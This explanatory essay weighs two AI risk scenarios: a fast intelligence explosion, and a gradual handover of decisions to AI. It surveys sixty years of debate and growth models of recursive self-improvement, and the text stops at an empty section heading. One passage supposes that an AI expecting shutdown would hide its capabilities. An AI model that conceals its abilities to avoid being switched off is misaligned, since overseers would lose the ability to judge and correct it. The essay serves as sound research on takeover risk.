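# Fast takeoff or gradual loss of control: which danger from AI is nearer?

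## What "fast takeoff" and "gradual loss of control" mean

People who take seriously the danger of losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how it would happen. Some think AI will start improving itself and pass human ability within months, leaving one system or a handful of them able to take power before anyone can respond. Writers call this rapid climb in ability a fast takeoff. Others expect humans to lose control without a sudden takeover, as companies, governments and individuals hand over one decision after another to AI, usually for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take the decisions back. This is called gradual loss of control, or gradual disempowerment.

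The two dangers call for different preparation. If a takeoff lasts weeks, the methods for keeping AI safe have to exist beforehand, and whoever builds the first system to take off has most of the influence over the outcome. If people gradually lose control over decades, prevention has to focus on labour markets, elections and decisions about what to automate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, preferred a slow takeoff because public alarm might then multiply the amount of safety work by hundreds. They still advised researchers to prepare for a fast one, because little other help would arrive in time.

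*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI systems band together to seize power. This is a reason to doubt the reasoning above, which treats extra time as good news.

### The terms

Compute means the hardware and processing that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. AI R&D means the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems take over part of AI R&D and help build successors that are better at it. If this loop is strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less, it is called an intelligence explosion.

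Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work, and a takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to establish these terms, used "fast" for minutes to days, "slow" for decades or centuries, and "moderate" for anything in between, according to the research group AI Impacts. An eight-month takeoff would be fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

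The endpoints are harder to define than the cut-offs, because nobody has an agreed test for "human-level" or "superintelligent". Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suggests watching physical technology instead. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft in 2028, the question is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while the physical world hardly changes, and then delivers centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. On the slow view, AI cannot fully drive its own improvement until machines also do the physical work behind it, so progress speeds up over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who dismiss the danger think automated science would only keep progress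 going or speed it up a little.

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. It happens through delegation, which means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person used to make. "Gradual loss of control" sometimes means something slightly different. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a risk taxonomy from 2025, uses it to mean that small disruptions pile up and weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such event and can run to its end without an identifiable turning point.

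### Sixty years of argument about speed

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did.

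According to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, in the magazine *Omni* and later wrote a paper on it for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the dates largely on steady improvement in computer hardware. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Vinge used the word more loosely, for the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that the human era might be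 over a month or two later, or even a day or two later.

Most of the essay is about that runaway, but it also describes a good part of how control could be lost gradually. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs along the way. He also thought that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Kulveit and colleagues later use much the same pressure to explain why firms and states would keep delegating to AI after the harms had become visible.

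In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question at length on their shared blog. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could redesign itself to gain ability very quickly, which he called "FOOM". In his post *Hard Takeoff* he compared this to money in a bond, which gains a fixed amount each year if the owner spends the interest (*y = mt*) but grows exponentially if the owner reinvests it (*dy/dt = my*). Yudkowsky argued that the feedback would be stronger still for an AI that improves the thing doing the improving. The process should either peter out or run away, he thought, and it would take a peculiar coincidence for it to proceed on a human timescale.

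One reader objected in a comment on the post that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. The reader is right about the equation, since a savings account at 2% also grows exponentially. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs evidence about how strong the loop is, and the bond comparison isn't such evidence.

Hanson argued from the history of economic growth. By his count, the world's growth rate has made only three sudden and lasting jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that anyone who groups self-improving AI with farming has nearly assumed the answer. Hanson also rejected Yudkowsky's reference class. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week, far more than most AI researchers or growth economists would accept. In real economies, he argued, dozens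 of factors speed one another up while diminishing returns slow them down, and the usual result is ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky said the figure was not his, and that he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, with the steep growth coming after it.

Near the end of their debate, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not depend on FOOM taking a week and would work just as well if it took two years. Hanson answered that if outsiders could see the AI after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of. Two years is too slow to count as a fast takeoff under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. The two men still disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project hidden from outsiders or across a whole economy, where everyone would notice it. Hanson's later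 post *Foom Debate, Again* describes the view he rejects as one in which a cheap machine in a basement takes over the world after, say, a weekend.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then argued the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone has an AI that transforms the world, someone should have one that transforms it a little less. He gave slow takeoff a testable definition, which is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

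Yudkowsky disagreed with almost every step of Christiano's argument. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* pieces together their scattered exchange. Yudkowsky said that there was no slightly worse atomic bomb before the atomic bomb, and that chimpanzees do not have a slightly worse civilisation than ours. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability. AI companies, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness and should pick up easy gains as they appear, which greatly weakens the chimpanzee comparison.

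Yudkowsky's other objection, that the economy may not show AI's progress even if that progress is smooth, holds up better. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, and an AI that expects people to switch it off has a motive to hide how capable it is. Economic output would then look ordinary until very late.

The two positions are also closer than the quarrel suggests. Christiano, the gradualist, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

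### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

World output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy therefore grows more than six times as fast as it does today for a time, before accelerating to 100% a year.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the point with a toy model. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced 1/81 of a unit, a little over 1% of human output. Over those four years the total rose from about one unit to two, and ordinary growth in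 human output makes that more than a full doubling. This takeoff therefore passes the test for a slow one, though people living through it would see AI go from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years.

In this model, takeoff would count as fast if AI output more than roughly tripled each year. If it grew tenfold each year, for example, the world economy would first double within a single year as AI output rose from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times human output. In the four years before that, AI would have added only about an eighth to the world economy, far short of a doubling.

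AI Impacts searched history for fast takeoffs, meaning times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since. By this definition, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. Christiano in effect predicted that an AI takeoff would follow the pattern of the past five thousand years, but at a speed no society has experienced.

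### Speed, start, shape, and who acts

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from packing four separate matters into the words "fast" and "slow".

How fast a change happens doesn't determine how soon it starts. Suppose researchers don't automate AI R&D until 2070, and superintelligence follows three weeks later. That would be a very fast takeoff, but it is more than forty years away. Meanwhile, companies have already handed some decisions to software. Kulveit and colleagues mention product recommendation, trading and logistics, while stressing that people still guide most economic activity. If these are early steps of gradual disempowerment, the slow danger has already begun, though it might take another half-century to cause harm. But they might not be, since people have long delegated tasks to machines while keeping the power to stop.

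Whether a change comes smoothly or in a jump is a separate question. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns, which were at first worse than crossbows and improved gradually, with aircraft and nuclear weapons, which quickly went from not working to working. Such jumps tend to happen when few people are working on a problem, as with early flight, or when nothing works until every piece is in place, as with a nuclear chain reaction. AI already attracts enormous effort, so a jump would need the second kind of cause.

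But progress can be smooth and still overwhelm people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 gets a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, changes everything.

A smooth takeoff may even arrive earlier than an abrupt one. If moderately capable AI already speeds up research, human-level AI arrives sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term "slow" for this reason, and its author had long taken the word to mean "later".

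Lastly, AI systems may seize power, or people may give it to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the newer accounts of catastrophe, observes that older accounts mostly describe a rapid seizure, while newer ones mostly describe people giving power away gradually. Other combinations are possible. A laboratory could give control away quickly by turning its whole research programme over to AI in one spring. AI systems that people had installed in ministries and power grids over twenty years could seize control at the end of that slow process. The same critique points out that the gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so someone who doubts that AI will keep improving has grounds to doubt both dangers.

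### What "realistic" and "near-term" would have to mean

Calling either danger realistic means that every step in the account could happen, and that the chance of all of them happening is large enough to act on. "Near-term" is harder to define because it can refer to the date the process starts or to the point of no return, after which people can no longer recover control, whether or not they have noticed.

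A fast takeoff reaches its point of no return almost as soon as it starts, but a slow process can take decades to get there. If harmful delegation began in 2015 and becomes irreversible in 2060, while an intelligence explosion begins in 2031 and becomes irreversible by that autumn, the explosion is the nearer danger even though it starts later. For anyone deciding what to do now, the point of no return matters more than the start, though the start limits how long there is to prepare.

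Forecasts rarely cover all three claims. Vinge gave a range of years for the creation of superhuman intelligence, but no odds that people would lose control afterwards. Christiano's one-in-three probability is about the shape of a takeoff and has no date. Neither figure is enough to estimate when it will be too late.

An economist watching world output could miss the point of no return in either scenario. If Yudkowsky is right, output may look unremarkable until just before the end. In a case that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, output booms and people grow richer while AI systems make a rising share of the decisions. Better signs would be the share of AI R&D that AI itself performs, and whether people who have delegated a decision can still reverse it.

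## The argument that AI could improve itself explosively

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few lines long. Once a machine could design better machines than people can, he wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. For today's AI, that conclusion depends on four claims:

- AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts.
- Developers can run enough copies of these systems to make up a huge research workforce.
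- The gains from each discovery outrun the rising difficulty of making the next one.
- Nothing else that research needs, such as data, hardware or time, holds the loop back.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will build human-level AI before long, that this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that superintelligence will soon follow. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban. Chalmers also required a method of building AI that developers can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction would not qualify, because it reliably produces human-level intelligence but can't be improved to produce superintelligence.

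Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. His conclusion is much weaker than the claim that takeoff will be fast, and it would still be true if superintelligence arrived forty years after human-level AI.

His argument relies most heavily on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose an AI designs a successor 10% better than itself. If every later system does the same, the gains compound without limit. If the gains instead keep halving, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21%.

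Chalmers thought the thesis plausible because even small differences in ability between people, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, seem to make a large difference to what they can design. David Thorstad, another philosopher, replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an explosion needs returns to stay high across a very large increase in intelligence, and the difference between two humans covers only a small part of that increase. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources put into it. Because his objections mostly concern the returns to research and the limits on the self-improvement loop, Thorstad could accept that AI will do expert research and still reject the explosion.

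### Doing the research and copying the researcher

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers and many of its results are easy to score. AI companies also know this work in detail and would gain a large commercial advantage from automating it. AI already writes most of the code at these companies, though it still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

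The harder part may be judging what to try. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect less help with new model designs, which take far more resources to test. They also point out that full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, although Good assumed it would. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow if new ideas became hard enough to find.

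Once one AI system can do a researcher's job, a company has as many such researchers as its computers can run. Chan and colleagues estimate how many that is. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The calculation is then

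*10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7*

or 20 million researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens needed for a day's work, Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost far more if it had to think for longer. The calculation also leaves none of OpenAI's capacity for paying customers. And eight hours' worth of generated text may not amount to eight hours of expert work. But even if these problems together made the estimate a hundred times too high, there would still be 200,000 AI researchers, far more than any AI company employs.

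It is less clear what so many researchers could achieve. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the standard economic model lets quantity make up for quality without limit. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that running large numbers of AI agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that the more agents and compute a company adds, the more the agents repeat one another's work.

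Economists represent this duplication with an exponent, λ, which is lower when more work is duplicated. If a company's research workforce grew 10,000-fold, research would go 10,000 times faster if λ were 1, 100 times faster if it were 0.5, and 10 times faster if it were 0.25. So even severe duplication would leave a large speed-up, provided the copies are as good as the people they replace and have the hardware to run their experiments.

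But a larger workforce speeds up research only once. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to make discoveries that enlarge or improve the workforce again, and do so faster than the remaining discoveries become harder.

### Whether the gains outrun the difficulty

In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Thorstad expects AI research to follow this pattern. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* likewise argues that each further improvement will take more effort, even as the AI doing the work gets better.

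Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set the growing AI workforce against these diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues do the same with an equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and *dA/dt* is how fast the software is improving. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *A^(−β) E^λ*. If research labour stays constant and β is 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

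Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that needs half as much compute lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

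For their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They estimate that the first would take 4.5 months. The next takes 3.4 months, then 2.6, then 2.0. After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the total time is

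*4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.*

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so the first half-year would not look like an explosion. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, which means progress over the 17 months is on average only about 2.4 times as fast as now.

Chan and colleagues took λ and β from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025), which estimated them for three areas of AI research. The central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would fizzle out.

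Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a value below 1 for computer chess. Tadepalli compares several of these results with a new estimate based on the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance:

| What improved | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
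| Running AI at a fixed performance | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The numbers come from a period when developers were also using far more compute each year. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from this extra compute, or been possible only because of it. In that case *r* would be lower for an AI workforce with fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers, which could bias the result either way.

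A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. The data barely determine λ, and if it is 1 while *r* stays at 1.39, the same calculation gives about 23 months to reach tenfold speed. Progress still accelerates, but it reaches that speed half a year later.

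A more basic worry is that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they work for a research workforce that doubles every few months.

Thorstad's point that intelligence rises more slowly than its inputs is another reason to expect low returns. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in rating points. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this pattern depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program's rating rises linearly when its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's objection but doesn't remove it, because without an agreed scale, no one can show that intelligence is growing quickly either.

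### Why some calculations find the loop too weak

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen once AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing hardware.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They also assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra index point then has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

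To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure is probably lower.

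Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic and calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He illustrates the loop's strength with Cunningham and colleagues' model. In that model, the loop would need to be about six times stronger if AI had made Anthropic's research 1.5 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times.

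Much of the disagreement is over how much extra research effort a company gets from better software. If *p* is the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1%, the loop sustains itself when *r × p* is greater than 1. Chan and colleagues assume full automation, so *p* is 1 and *r × p* is about 1.39. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, *r* is 1, so *r × p* equals *p*, which is about 0.56 even with the generous fourfold figure.

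These results can both be right. While people still do much of the research, an improvement in AI speeds up only part of the work. As AI takes over more of the work, *p* should rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect this, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues accept that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the threshold for an explosion.

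The disagreement over *r* is harder to settle. If *r* is 1 or less, even full automation won't produce an explosion in this model unless *p* rises above 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say this implies that research inputs are now growing much faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower *r* unless efficiency has also been improving faster.

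Neither calculation is precise enough to settle the question. Two of the paper's nine authors call their numbers "very loose" in a note for the evaluation group METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR later examined research at Anthropic and found that AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help. However, Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

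Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards, which he considers "far from inevitable". He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he previously thought. Researchers also got roughly a twofold speed-up from that labour without running short of compute for experiments. This rules out the strictest versions of the claim that compute will hold research back, though a shortage could still appear later. Davidson also thinks some recent progress came because research was easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts.

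### Cheaper AI and cleverer AI

The equation for *dA/dt* uses one number for software quality, but AI can improve in two different ways. It can come to need less computing power, so that the same hardware supports more AI researchers, or it can become cleverer, so that it does work no earlier system could do. Ord points out that models of an intelligence explosion often describe only the first. He calls the result a labour explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows rapidly while each one stays as clever as before.

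Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires AI to get both cheaper and cleverer. If AI only gets cheaper, a company ends up with a vast workforce that still can't do certain tasks, and the people who have to do them limit the pace of everything else. If AI only gets cleverer, it can do more kinds of task, but the company has to spread the same computing power across all of them. Whether research keeps accelerating therefore depends on the slower of the two kinds of progress.

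In Tadepalli's model, each kind has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1. For cheaper AI, efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Measuring cleverness takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or knows what share of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. He combines this with data on how long tasks take skilled people, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. After removing the progress that came from extra compute, he gets returns of 3.45.

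The second number is less certain than it looks because Tadepalli assumes that longer tasks are harder and that the tasks in METR's tests resemble the rest of AI research. Ord notes that a model could in principle reach an infinite time horizon by becoming perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the tests, and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. If the hardest part of research is having an original idea, the time horizon may be a poor measure of a model's ability to do it.

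Even if we accept the method, its estimates are very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for cheaper AI and from 0.60 to 8.22 for cleverer AI. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of runs. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

The runs suggest that measuring how fast efficiency grows would help most. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. Published estimates of this growth rate differ by a factor of ten. Companies could narrow the range by reporting how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task is falling.

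### What else could hold the loop back

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies even if returns are high. Suppose a tenth of research time goes to work that AI can't speed up. Even if AI did the rest instantly, research would be only ten times as fast. An explosion requires AI to keep shrinking the remaining human share, as it does in Tadepalli's model.

The same thing can happen among the parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves one part of the training process very quickly but not another. Total progress surges at first, then stalls because the neglected part uses up most of the compute. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a piece of code already runs at half the maximum possible speed, it can never be made more than twice as fast. AI progress could therefore speed up in a way that looks like the start of an explosion, then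 slow down.

Data is another possible limit. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research should suit the same approach, since an AI can make a change and test it. Biology is harder because testing an idea requires a slow and expensive experiment.

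AI might improve explosively at AI research and much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. The resulting system would not be superintelligent, because superintelligence isn't limited to a few fields. But it might still discover how to make AI learn broadly, and AI's other abilities would then catch up quickly.

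*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also considers feedback loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production as well as software. If better software alone isn't enough, these loops could still produce an explosion, though a more gradual one at first.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that several such loops, each too weak to sustain itself, can be strong enough together. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI companies, which earn money from better AI and spend it on more compute and data. In a simplified version, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is greater than 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.44. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also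 find that an explosion is possible even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over the others quickly enough.

These wider loops do more to support the case for an eventual explosion than for a sudden one, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can install new software the day it is ready.

### How sudden an explosion could be

In the worked example with *r* = 1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. The quality of AI software then becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. But researchers might still use the equation to predict the months before, so it matters whether the curve is right up to that point.

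Ord argues that it is probably too steep, because the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if AI got slightly better every second and immediately used the gain to improve itself further. In reality, developers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

He proves that a singularity requires the gains from all the rounds of improvement to add up to infinity and the lengths of those rounds to add up to a finite total. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and even a fixed gain per round is enough for a singularity. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit even though the rounds shrink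 towards zero, and there is no singularity, however large the gains are.

Suppose software in the worked example improves at the same initial rate and with the same exponents, but each round takes three months and AI can use its gains only when the round ends. After 18 months, software quality has risen about 18-fold, compared with about 1,900-fold in the continuous version, which reaches infinity a month later. With three-month rounds, quality still grows faster than exponentially and has risen about 110-fold after two years, but it never reaches a singularity.

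Three months is a realistic length for a round today, since the largest training runs can take that long or longer. Developers could shorten rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. AI could also speed up training, a possibility that Eth and Davidson consider. But Ord doubts that anyone can bring the length of a round close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around itself, take seconds but change only a small part of the system. They would probably run out of improvements unless the underlying model changed too.

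Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, each round gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit.

That limit could be far below the greatest intelligence possible. An explosion could stop because the training data lack certain kinds of knowledge, or because developers have got everything they can out of neural networks or silicon chips. Two explosions with different starting points could also end at different levels. This matters when judging the danger, because people often picture the AI at the end of an explosion as a perfect reasoner that can do almost anything.

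Ord's result also makes it harder to tell whether an explosion under way will lead to a singularity. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the standard equation, growth that keeps accelerating like this leads to a singularity, but Ord shows that it can also continue for ever without one. We can't tell which will happen from a few months of measurements, so he suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times as well.

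But AI could outpace the people trying to control it without approaching a singularity. If self-improvement made AI research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, each year would still bring a decade of AI progress at the earlier pace.

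## Whether it depends on Moore's Law

Vinge based his 1993 forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If the case for a fast takeoff still depends on that trend, slower progress in chip-making should make people less worried about one.

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It covers only transistor counts, not how much computing a dollar buys, how many chips companies will buy, or what AI will be able to do with them. People often use the name for the falling price of computing too, because for decades computing got cheaper as transistors shrank.

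### Forecasts built on hardware

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain would therefore take

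*10^6 × 10 × 100 × 10^5 = 10^14*

instructions a second. Moravec expected computers this powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense at about that price.

His estimate of the brain's computing power had already risen a hundredfold from 10^12, the earlier figure he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. If computing power doubles every two years, a hundredfold error moves the forecast by about 13 years.

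Bostrom used similar estimates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* to argue that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated the falling price of computing, and his best-known date for human-level AI is 2029. Although Kurzweil is associated with the word "singularity", he didn't expect one in the mathematical sense. Ord notes that Kurzweil thought the growth rate would itself grow exponentially, but doubted that a finite world could produce infinite computing power.

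Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, found that hardware capable of a billion calculations a second cost about $3, against roughly $1 on his graph. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, cost $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Dally (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the chip's speed as 4 × 10^15 operations a second in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*. That is about 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second for every $1,000, slightly more than Moravec's figure for the brain. The comparison favors Moravec, because it counts very simple operations and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

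Moravec was wrong about how people would use the hardware. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were millions of "inexpensive original-model humans". AI companies didn't wait for the $1,000 machine, partly because one trained model can serve millions of customers. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That equals about 60 million human brains by Moravec's yardstick. AI still fails at some tasks that a single researcher can complete, so we can't use the yardstick to predict when AI will match people.

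### AI researchers that run on the chips they improve

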